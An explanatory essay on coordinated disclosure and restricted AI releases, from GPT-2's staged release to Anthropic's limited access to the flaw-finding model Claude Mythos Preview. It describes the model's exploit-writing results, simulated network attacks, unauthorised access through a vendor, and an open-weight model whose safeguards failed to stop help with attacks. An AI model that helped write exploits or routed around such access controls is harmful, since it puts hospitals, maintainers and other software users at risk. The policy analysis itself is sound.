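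Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, objected: "Eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up". A deadline cannot speed up a volunteer who already spends every evening on reports, and if he quits, repairs to his project stop.

Silvanovich replied that volunteers were already keeping up. She wrote that every flaw Project Zero reported to a volunteer-run project in 2026 was fixed in less than thirty days, except one that took 31. The team's public table supports her claim, but the sample is small. It lists five closed reports for the Linux kernel, four for FreeType, a library that draws text, and one for the image library libheif. Many kernel developers are paid for this work. Project Zero also writes unusually good reports, and a maintainer who fixes a flaw it reported within a week may be leaving many other reports untouched.

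The volume of other reports is the stronger part of Hutchins's case. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws discovered in 2026 by November, more than double the total for 2025. Josh Bressers, who runs coordinated disclosure at VulnCheck, told ITPro that defenders were "well past the point of being able to 'patch faster'". Backlogs are already long. By Anthropic's count, only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported by 2 November had a known patch.

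Anthropic acknowledges the strain and promises to send a suggested patch or another way to limit the damage where it can, and to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. According to Infosecurity Magazine, maintainers get thirty more days before Anthropic publishes serious flaws that had already passed the old ninety-day deadline. The new deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from Anthropic's automatic scanner for open-source code. Pacing helps volunteer maintainers, but others can still rediscover the flaws that Anthropic holds back in the meantime, and the deadline for those flaws has not started.

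The public table suggests that thirty days will be a serious change for commercial vendors. Of the 57 closed reports from 2026, vendors closed 54 within ninety days and 36 within sixty, but only 19 within thirty. At that pace, two-thirds of such reports in 2028 would become public before a fix. A company that releases patches on one Tuesday a month will usually have only one patch day within the thirty days, and sometimes none, because those Tuesdays can be 35 days apart. But Microsoft met that limit for both of the Windows flaws in the table, fixing them on its normal patch day after 8 and 19 days.

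Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys agreed that the vendors' complaint was fair, but thought the alternative was "letting attackers set the deadline". Google will face as much pressure as anyone. By 3 November, six reports in the table had passed their ninety-day deadline without a fix, and five of them concerned Google's own Android software and Pixel phones.

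## How does releasing a capability differ from disclosing a flaw?

Even a thirty-day deadline rests on four assumptions: the finder has identified a single flaw, a maintainer can repair it, the secret will probably last a few weeks, and a patch should be ready before the date. Where these hold, as they more or less do for the image library, a short period of secrecy helps users more than attackers. A company that holds back a flaw-finding model relies on versions of the same assumptions, but each takes a different form for a model.

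AI researchers borrowed the idea of responsible disclosure years before any model could find thousands of security flaws. They first tried to apply it to a model that wrote text.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write paragraphs of believable prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news, impersonation and spam among the model's possible misuses. The company therefore published only a much smaller version, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It knew that other researchers could build and publish a similar model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first, giving the field time to discuss the consequences.

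That same month, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that the analogy did not hold. OpenAI could not report the problem to a vendor, because the weakness lay in people's trust in what they read, and it had given no date for a full release. EFF also saw no finite period in which secrecy would reduce the risk. It expected the risk to grow as powerful institutions built their own versions while the public learned little about them.

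OpenAI partly addressed the complaint about dates by releasing GPT-2 in stages. It published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company could look for misuse of each version before it released a stronger one. An ordinary embargo doesn't allow this, because a finder can hold back her exploit but can't release a weaker version of the flaw to see how criminals use it.

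By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had publicly released a full-size version. A student in Munich decided against publishing his copy after talking to other researchers. Two students at Brown University did publish theirs, partly to show that replication was feasible. One of them, Vanya Cohen, told MIT Technology Review that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

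The main countermeasure, software that recognises machine-written text, wasn't ready. In August, OpenAI put the accuracy of such detectors in the low to mid-90s percent, and estimated that a useful one would need at least 99.9%. The gap matters because most text is written by people. If 100 of 10,000 articles are machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it flags 95 machine-written articles and 495 written by people, so more than four in five flagged articles are false positives. OpenAI still released the full model three months later.

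Solaiman and colleagues had found minimal evidence of misuse by then. This could mean that the delay prevented harm or that the danger was small from the start. The company mostly watched public forums and admitted that governments and skilled criminals are much harder to observe. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that developers should consider misuse before they release anything. This seems right as a general habit, but it doesn't answer EFF's point that a delay needs an end and someone who can use the time.

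### Code is easier to repair than trust

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, traced much of the argument over GPT-2 to computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, the other Brown student, told them that software embargoes often last only about a month, and criticised OpenAI for waiting much longer. Researchers who published similar models had also borrowed the usual argument for full disclosure, that attackers would build such models anyway and defenders needed to study them.

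Shevlane and Dafoe accepted that publishing software flaws often helps defenders, but for reasons particular to software. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. An attacker may also find the flaw independently. This account is too optimistic about patching, as the September hospital case shows, but it fits many ordinary flaws.

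AI misuse often can't be fixed with a patch, as software flaws usually can. In one case, criminals used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. Nobody can patch people's habit of recognising each other by voice, and most people wouldn't want to lose it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does.

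Their main doubt applies less to a model that finds software flaws, because the harm it enables depends on flaws in code. The maintainer can patch the image library whether a person or a model found the problem. In this respect, Claude Mythos Preview was a much better candidate for an embargo than GPT-2.

Their work also helps to identify which attackers a restricted-access period keeps out. Publication most benefits people who can use a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, a range that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". An intelligence agency with its own researchers gains little from the general release of a flaw-finding model, but a ransomware gang that can run an exploit and can't write one gains a great deal. If the model can also run the exploit, the zone extends to people with hardly any skill. Withholding the model can therefore be worthwhile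 even if it doesn't stop the most capable attackers.

### One flaw against ten thousand projects

The researcher who wrote to the maintainer in March knew exactly what she was keeping secret, while a company that withholds a model knows only the flaws that it or its partners have already used the model to find. The model can find more on demand, including in software that nobody has yet scanned.

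In the library's case, the report covers one flaw. If the maintainer has a patch by day 60, the publication on day 90 describes a problem he has already fixed, though the hospital and others still have to install the patch. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model can find flaws in 10,000 projects. In three months the chosen defenders scan 700 of them, and maintainers fix everything the scans find. The company then releases the model. Criminals who use it on those 700 projects find little, but the other 9,300 are as vulnerable as they were before the restricted-access period, so for them general release works much like full disclosure.

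Counting projects understates how useful the defenders' work is, because some projects have far more users than others. Suppose the second most used project has half as many users as the first, the third has a third as many, and so on. If defenders start with the most used projects and keep scanning 700 every three months, they make the following progress.

| Restricted-access period | Projects scanned | Share of projects | Share of all use |
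|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 700 | 7% | 73% |
| 8 months | 1,867 | 19% | 83% |
| 12 months | 2,800 | 28% | 87% |
| 36 months | 8,400 | 84% | 98% |

On these assumptions, the first three months protect nearly three-quarters of use, and the next five add only ten percentage points. This favours a short restricted-access period over a long one. But an attacker needs only one way into a hospital, so protecting 73% of its software does not make it 73% safe. The unprotected software may also include the programs that control the scanner or the heating.

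Attackers have to search too. A gang that could scan 50 projects a week would need more than three and a half years to get through the 9,300, so it wouldn't reach most of them for a long time. Their maintainers could use that time, since they also get the model on release day, but they can't know which projects the gang will scan first.

All this assumes that a scan leaves few flaws for the next person to find. Some support comes from Jacob Bachmeyer's argument that maintainers should treat AI-found flaws as public because a language model will give similar answers to anyone who asks a similar question. That weakens an embargo on a single flaw but helps a restricted-access period, since defenders who use the model first should find many of the flaws that criminals would later find with it.

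A deeper uncertainty is whether software contains a limited number of flaws. MTS's *Cybersecurity after Mythos*, a newsletter article based on interviews with security specialists, recalls a question made famous by Dan Geer of the investment firm In-Q-Tel, who asked whether we can count flaws in software as we might count frogs in a pond. If the supply is endless, repairs don't reduce the number of flaws left for attackers, and a head start does little for defenders. MTS thinks the early results from Mythos suggest a limit. The model found one very old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and several hundred in the Firefox browser, which is what we would expect if each further flaw takes more effort to find.

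This is thin evidence. The counts also depend on how long people searched, and both projects had received far more scrutiny than most. Even if defenders fix every flaw that one model can find, a better model may find others, and programmers keep adding new code. MTS suggests watching how well the next generation of models finds flaws in software that defenders have already hardened with AI. If those models find few serious ones, the case for a head start becomes much stronger.

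### Many repairers and no vendor

An embargo usually includes the people who can fix the flaw, and leaving out everyone else does fairly little harm. The hospital, for example, could do little with early details of the library's flaw. Leaving a maintainer out of a restricted-access period does more harm, because the company is withholding the tool he would use to find flaws in his own code. Cohen's complaint about countermeasures therefore applies more strongly to a flaw-finding model than to GPT-2.

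The main concern in the essay on Schneier on Security was unusual software, such as medical devices, industrial control systems and regional banking programs. Mythos is probably weakest there when used on its own, since its training would have included less such code, but an attacker who knows the field could guide it. The essay therefore recommended access for specialists in those fields as well as for large vendors.

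A company can reduce this drawback by scanning other people's software itself and sending the maintainers the results, as Anthropic does, so that they don't need the model. This works well for open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, but less well for the hospital's X-ray viewer, because the supplier would have to either hand over its private code or get access to the model.

Nobody can patch the release itself, so the early warning has to reach the many organisations that can repair what it puts at risk. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes a central body to organise this and bases its scheme "loosely" on coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Dual-use capabilities are useful for both serious harm and defence. Under this scheme, whoever finds one in a model, usually the model's developer, would report it to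 a coordinator, ideally inside the US government. The coordinator would pass the report to the agencies and companies that can respond.

In the proposal's cyber scenario, a developer discovers during training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, and CISA checks the claim. Government agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws and get them patched. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and achieves almost nothing with it.

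That story describes success without showing that it is likely. It assumes that the rival needs a year and that the important repairs take less. The proposal is more helpful on what makes the delay possible. Hostile parties must either be unaware that the ability exists or lack access to a model that has it. These conditions are nearly the same for a single flaw, since anyone who knows the details can start writing an exploit. But people can know what a model is able to do without having access to it. Anthropic announced Mythos publicly in April and still controlled who could use it. A company can therefore warn people about a capability, and argue in public about who should get it early, without giving it away. But rivals also learn from the announcement what is achievable.

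Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon were working on AI security at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy when they and their colleagues coined the term "differential access" in a May 2025 report. The term describes arrangements that give defenders an advantage over attackers. One of their proposals was a small coalition of developers and "keystone defenders", with suggested members including Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation. All three later became partners in Anthropic's programme.

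Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, now argue that such a coalition is only a start. Hospitals, water utilities and ports need someone to turn the model into a tool that fits their systems, and many need people to install and supervise it. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to choose which defenders to help first and to pay for this work. They also accept that restricting access delays useful products, makes a developer's claims harder to check, and divides organisations into those with AI and those without.

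Wider access might just produce more reports that nobody can handle. Jeremy Stanley, whose projects already allow embargoes of up to 90 days, wrote in April that their processes were "bursting at the seams". Ee and Kraprayoon make a similar point about patches, which developers must test carefully because a bad one can do great damage, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did to airports in 2024. They therefore favour tools for sorting reports and writing patches over more tools for finding flaws. But the fourth premise remains in doubt, because a maintainer who receives early access may still not have a fix by release day.

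A release date also puts pressure on the wrong people. A disclosure deadline applies to a vendor that already has a report, whereas a capability's release date affects thousands of maintainers, most of whom have received no report and can do little to prepare. The developer chooses the date and loses sales until the release.

### A rival instead of a second finder

The main threat to keeping a flaw secret is that someone else will find it. The equivalent threat to withholding a model is that a rival developer will release a comparable one, which would cause the losses all at once. If each of 1,000 secret flaws has a 5% chance of rediscovery within the year, about 50 will probably become known to someone else. If there is instead a 5% chance each year that a rival releases a comparable model, the average loss may be similar, but most years will bring no loss. Once a rival does release one,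 anyone can use it to look for all 1,000 flaws and for others that the first company has never seen.

The threat also grows with time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that controlling the spread of advanced AI becomes less feasible as more developers build it. This is hard to avoid because, as the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, even as the cost of training the very best model keeps rising. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later.

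Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed preventing the spread of models that terrorists could misuse. She thought a permanent ban would require more and more surveillance and still fail. She would instead treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer" and use it to prepare.

The buffer is a looser idea than an embargo, and probably a more realistic one. Its end depends on how fast other developers progress, not on an agreement among the participants, and they don't have to repair every flaw before then. Toner's suggestions include training the operators of critical infrastructure and planning how to recover from a large attack. A hospital that can restore its records from a clean backup is better off even if nobody ever finds the flaw in its viewer.

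She doesn't claim that the buffer will be long enough. A new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, and infrastructure operators might take years to change their practices. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that models with downloadable weights usually catch up with the best models in about eight months. At the pace assumed in the table, defenders would have scanned fewer than 1,900 of the 10,000 projects by then. Even in the scanned projects, a rival's model may find flaws that the first model missed. Project Zero's comparison of Big Sleep and Fuzzilli showed how much two tools' findings can differ, although those two work on quite different principles.

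Shevlane and Dafoe advise each researcher to ask which decision the whole field should make, because otherwise everyone can excuse their own publication by pointing to somebody else's. The same reasoning applies to a developer that wants to release its model early because a rival soon will. The advice works less well when some rivals would never follow it, such as a hostile state's laboratories. Even then, the rival's progress is a better reason to speed up repairs than to give local criminals the model a few months sooner.

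### Access that a company can take back

Once a researcher publishes a library's flaw, she can't make it secret again. A company has more control over a model that runs on its own servers, because customers never receive the weights. According to *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a developer can restrict who uses the model, how often, for what purposes and with which abilities, or withdraw it altogether. A company can therefore open its model to more people in steps and stop if it sees attacks, much as OpenAI hoped to do with GPT-2.

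This control also limits what a partner can leak. A partner in a restricted-access period can leak the flaws it finds or let a criminal use its account, but it can't pass on the model because it never has a copy. Adding the fifty-first partner is therefore less dangerous than adding a fifty-first vendor to the Meltdown embargo, at least while the company watches how its partners use the model. This weakens the case for keeping the group very small.

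The company's control has limits. A maintainer checking his own library and a criminal looking for a way into it may type the same request, so the company has to judge people as well as requests. Banning the criminal later doesn't take back the exploits he has already obtained. The weights can also leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

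If a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone with suitable computers can run it unobserved and try to train away its refusals. General release of such a model is as final as publishing a flaw, and it covers every project the model can read.

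## What happened when Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview?

Anthropic controlled who could use Claude Mythos Preview because it offered the model only as a hosted service, but it had less control over news that the model existed.

### A leak twelve days early

*Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March 2026 that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them, including a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. The software behind Anthropic's blog makes uploaded files public unless someone changes a setting, and the company blamed human error.

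In the leaked draft, Anthropic described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". It planned to give some organisations early access so they could strengthen their code before attackers had similar tools. The leak didn't give anyone access to Mythos, so the restriction still held, but rivals learned a little sooner what Anthropic thought a model could do.

The draft also described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release, so Anthropic may have given up less by holding it back than its security warnings suggest. Giving defenders a head start was at least part of the plan before the leak, though a draft announcement is still publicity and weak evidence of a company's motives.

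### Who got the model, and until when?

Anthropic announced the restriction on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which named eleven partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Many of the partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so counting from 7 April somewhat understates their head start.

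Participants could use Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover most of the cost during the trial. After that, they would pay $25 for each million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 for each million it produced. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. A volunteer like the maintainer of the image library could apply for access through a separate programme for open source, if he knew about it.

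Anthropic set no end date for the restriction. Its only deadline was to publish a report on the project within 90 days. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself to everyone, but hoped eventually to release other models of the same class. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block those models' most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test these safeguards on a less capable model.

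CERT/CC, which wants every embargo to have an exact end date, would presumably object to this. The restriction also differed from an embargo because Anthropic was waiting for its own safeguards, whereas the researcher who found the flaw in the image library waits for a patch. If the safeguards worked well enough, Anthropic could release a model of this class while thousands of flaws were still open, because criminals would not be able to make the model exploit them. Without working safeguards, the restriction would continue even after maintainers had fixed every flaw.

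But the head start was also meant to protect people from other companies' models, and Anthropic could not control when those would appear. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards.

### What Mythos Preview could do

Most of the early evidence came from Anthropic. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers looked for flaws. They put a program and its source code in a test environment without internet access and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. They told each copy of the model to focus on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain interesting bugs. Another copy then checked whether each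 reported flaw was real and important.

The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD this way. When one computer sends data to another, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived. OpenBSD checked the end of each reported stretch but not the start. An attacker could give a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, and the system treated one number as both below one limit and above another. It deleted the only entry in a list, tried to attach a new entry to it, and crashed. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, and a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost nearly $20,000.

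The best-known result comes from Anthropic's test of whether Mythos Preview and the company's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, could turn known flaws in Firefox 147 into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, and Mozilla had fixed them all in the next version. In the test, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and got partial control of the processor in 29 more cases.

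The researchers used a test program that imitated one part of Firefox and left out the sandbox, a barrier that stops code in a web page from reaching the rest of the machine. A real attacker would also have to get past the sandbox, so these were not 181 ways to take over somebody's computer. Nor were they 181 new flaws. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview did get past the sandbox in another case by combining four flaws in a web browser, but they could not publish the details while the flaws were unpatched.

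A wider test covered about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. The researchers graded the worst crash each model could cause on a scale from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 caused between 250 and 275 crashes at the two lowest levels, one at level 3, and none above that. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels and took full control of ten fully patched programs.

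On this test, the new model was a little more than twice as good at causing minor crashes and far better at turning a flaw into control of a program. The second ability worried Anthropic most. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call it one of the main reasons for the restriction. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers without security training who asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. If that is typical, general release would mostly help attackers in the "Goldilocks zone", whom restricting access can keep out.

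Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, soon tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one of the tests, "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The attack would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all of it, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

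The simulated company was an easy target because the model already had access to its network, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own once it was inside their networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the part involving ordinary office systems.

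### The confidentiality terms

CERT/CC treats an embargo as an informal agreement among peers, but Project Glasswing's secrecy rested on contracts. Anthropic said that the project never had a specific non-disclosure agreement. However, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that the contracts under which partners used the model included confidentiality terms. Anthropic said that partners had asked for these terms because they feared that attackers would target them and wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings.

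Those fears are reasonable, because a bank that admits to finding hundreds of flaws in its systems gives criminals a reason to look at it before it has finished the repairs. But many flaws are in software that other organisations also use. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that rely on similar software. His office published the letter on 18 May in *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026).

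By then Anthropic had begun to loosen the terms. The previous week it had started telling partners that they could generally say they were in the project and share findings, tools and code from it at their discretion. They could share these with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, regulators, maintainers and the press, as long as they followed the usual norms of responsible disclosure.

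Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reported that Anthropic had told partners about it in the days before the letter came out, so the published letter is unlikely to have been the cause. Regulators had also been making much the same argument in private, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. Tech Brew reported that OpenAI and the French company Mistral were meanwhile offering their own models to organisations that lacked Mythos, including European banks.

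Telling more people about an unfixed flaw raises the risk of a leak. At the made-up daily leak rate of 1 in 10,000 used earlier, a flaw known to one partner has a 99% chance of staying secret for 90 days. If the partner also tells twenty regional banks, the chance falls to 83%. The banks can't patch their supplier's software, but they may be able to switch off the affected part or watch for attacks, so it could still be right to tell them about a serious flaw. Terms that might make a partner hesitate to tell the maintainer are much harder to justify, because the maintainer needs to know before anyone can repair the flaw.

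The earlier terms resembled Intel's rule in 2017 that Linux companies that already knew about Meltdown could not discuss it with each other. Anthropic corrected the problem sooner, about five weeks after the announcement, while Intel kept its rule until the last week of December. But the new terms allow partners to share information without requiring them to, so JPMorganChase can decide whether to warn a small bank about a flaw in software they both use.

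### Who had to wait?

Governments heard about Mythos Preview earlier than they had about Meltdown. Anthropic was already discussing the model with US officials when it announced Project Glasswing. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reports further briefings in May. That month the Pentagon was using the model to find and patch flaws across the US government, even as it was trying to stop using Anthropic's products.

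| Party | What it received | When | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many of the launch partners | Use of the model | Several weeks before 7 April | Anthropic |
| More than 40 other organisations | Use of the model | By 7 April | Anthropic |
| Chief information officers of US agencies | Briefings on defending against such models | 7 and 8 May | Nextgov/FCW |
| UK banks | A briefing | May | The Next Web |
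| Regional and community banks in the US | Findings that partners chose to share | From mid-May | American Banker |
| House Homeland Security Committee | A briefing | Mid-May | Nextgov/FCW |
| About 150 more organisations | Use of the model | From 2 June, after meeting security requirements | Anthropic |

JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners. Smaller banks had to rely on what partners and software suppliers told them. Financial regulators outside the project needed to know which risks the banks shared. At the request of Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. A briefing is useful to regulators, but much less useful to organisations that have code to repair.

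On 15 May, three days before the looser terms became public, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the UK Treasury told financial firms to take active steps against the risks from advanced AI. They warned that firms that had neglected basic security would become more exposed. The advice was useful even to banks without Mythos, since they could install updates and keep backups without the model.

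The June group raised the total from 50 organisations to roughly 200. It spanned more than 15 countries and included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, few of which had been in the first group. Many of the new members were companies or non-profits whose code other organisations depend on. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

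Choosing members by how many people an attack would affect is sensible while places are scarce, but it puts a volunteer who maintains an image library near the back of the queue unless someone notices how many products contain it. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the best tools of this kind. It later moved to a broader system, and in October placed Glasswing's members in one of three access tiers for security professionals.

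### How long did the head start last?

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access despite the restriction on the day of the announcement, and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg cited one unnamed person and documents it had seen. In Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of access through one of its outside vendors.

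The group was reportedly not using Mythos for cybersecurity. A criminal group that got in the same way could have obtained exploits before anyone noticed. Still, a few intruders on a hosted service do less harm than a general release, which gives every criminal the model at once. The incident suggests outside suppliers need as much attention as the partners on the official list.

OpenAI announced a rival model, GPT-5.5, 16 days later, on 23 April, according to TechWyse's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5 With Expanded Agentic Capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs, the same number as Mythos Preview in its first test. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed it in 6 of 10 runs and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10.

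Ten runs are too few to rank the models with any confidence. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. Even if GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos had the same success rate, close to one half, a gap at least as large as the observed three against six would appear in about a quarter of such comparisons.

The simulation also tests a different skill from the one that most worried Anthropic. The model has to work its way through a network that already contains weaknesses, rather than find an unknown flaw in a well-tested browser and turn it into an exploit. The two models scored close together on AISI's shorter tests, which include finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. GPT-5.5 succeeded every time on five of the six longest tasks, and Mythos Preview on all six. Because both models got nearly everything right, these tests can no longer show which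 is better.

So GPT-5.5 probably had much of the same ability, though exactly how much is unclear. Its release still wasn't equivalent to a general release of Mythos Preview without restrictions. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 widely but added stricter automatic filters for risky cyber requests, which it admitted some users might find annoying at first. The next day it updated the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) to cover safeguards for customers who build the model into their own software.

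Defenders who verify their identity can get fewer refusals through OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* reports that OpenAI still blocks their requests to steal passwords, spread malicious software or attack other people's systems without permission. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a more permissive version for a smaller group of defenders on 7 May.

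OpenAI therefore restricted what most people could do with its model, while Anthropic restricted who could use its model. OpenAI's approach lets maintainers start work without an invitation, but it protects the public only as well as its filters work. AISI's simulation measures whether a model can carry out an attack, not how often a criminal with an ordinary account could persuade OpenAI's public service to help with one. That frequency matters more for the length of the head start.

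A model with downloadable weights would end the head start more completely. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two leading ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short cyber tasks as models released four months earlier, including Opus 4.6. On the simulated network attacks, it performed like Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it, on the short tasks but did worse on the network attack.

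AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag seems to have shortened. If a lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to Mythos Preview, an open model would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this inference because Mythos Preview was an unusually large jump, which open developers might take longer to repeat. The comparison may also make open models look slightly weaker than they are, because AISI didn't try to optimise its set-up for them.

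On 16 July, 100 days after Anthropic's announcement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a stronger open model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found that it performed significantly below the newest closed models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits or attacks. The newest closed models were by then a harder standard than Mythos Preview, so the comparison doesn't show exactly how far Kimi K3 was behind the model that Anthropic had held back.

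Price matters too, because an attacker can make up for a low success rate with more attempts. AISI estimated that one long run of its network simulation cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. If the weaker model had a small chance of succeeding on each run, the extra runs would make at least one success much more likely, but they would not help if it always got stuck at the same step.

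The evidence suggests that the restriction gave Anthropic's partners a little over two weeks before a broadly comparable rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, appeared, and at least two months before criminals could download an equivalent. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. That is compatible with OpenAI already having one, but the early arrival of GPT-5.5 shows the risk of planning repairs around the forecast.

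Some attacks don't require a model like Mythos. MTS pointed out in June that most security incidents don't involve unknown flaws. During the debate over Mythos, attackers used stolen passwords to put a worm called Mini Shai-Hulud into public software packages, where it stole more passwords and spread. A better tool for finding flaws would not necessarily have prevented this, so a hospital that uses the head start only to scan code may neglect cheaper protection.

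### Could outsiders check the claims?

Project Glasswing also depended on people accepting Anthropic's account of a model that they could not test. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained that the company had presented the model's successes and left out its failures. They wanted to know how often Mythos Preview reported flaws in code that had none. Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports, and came within one level of it in 98%. But these figures don't measure how often the model raised false alarms, and the model had already done some checking of those reports.

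False alarms waste maintainers' time. Anthropic mostly looked for flaws in how programs use memory, which can be confirmed with a tool that detects the faulty access when the program runs. Carlini and colleagues say this is why they had seen no false alarms in their FFmpeg results. The tool doesn't help with mistakes in a program's logic, such as an online shop that lets a customer skip the payment page.

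Anthropic also published hashes for several of its unpublished findings so that people could check them later. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document, and nobody can work out the document from it. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can repeat the calculation to confirm that Anthropic had the same document in April. Until then, readers can't verify that it describes a serious flaw. Anthropic promised to publish each document no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw.

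Outside users soon provided some evidence of the model's abilities. According to MTS, the security company Calif used Mythos in defeating a new memory protection in Apple's M5 chip. XBOW, which uses AI to test its customers' security, found the model substantially better than earlier ones at suggesting possible flaws, with some caveats. Most critics lacked the access these companies had, but the results make it hard to dismiss the model as pure marketing.

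Critics also said that Mythos Preview might not be unusually capable. Schneier and Lie reported that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone could use. If public models could find the same flaws just as easily, withholding Mythos would mostly inconvenience defenders.

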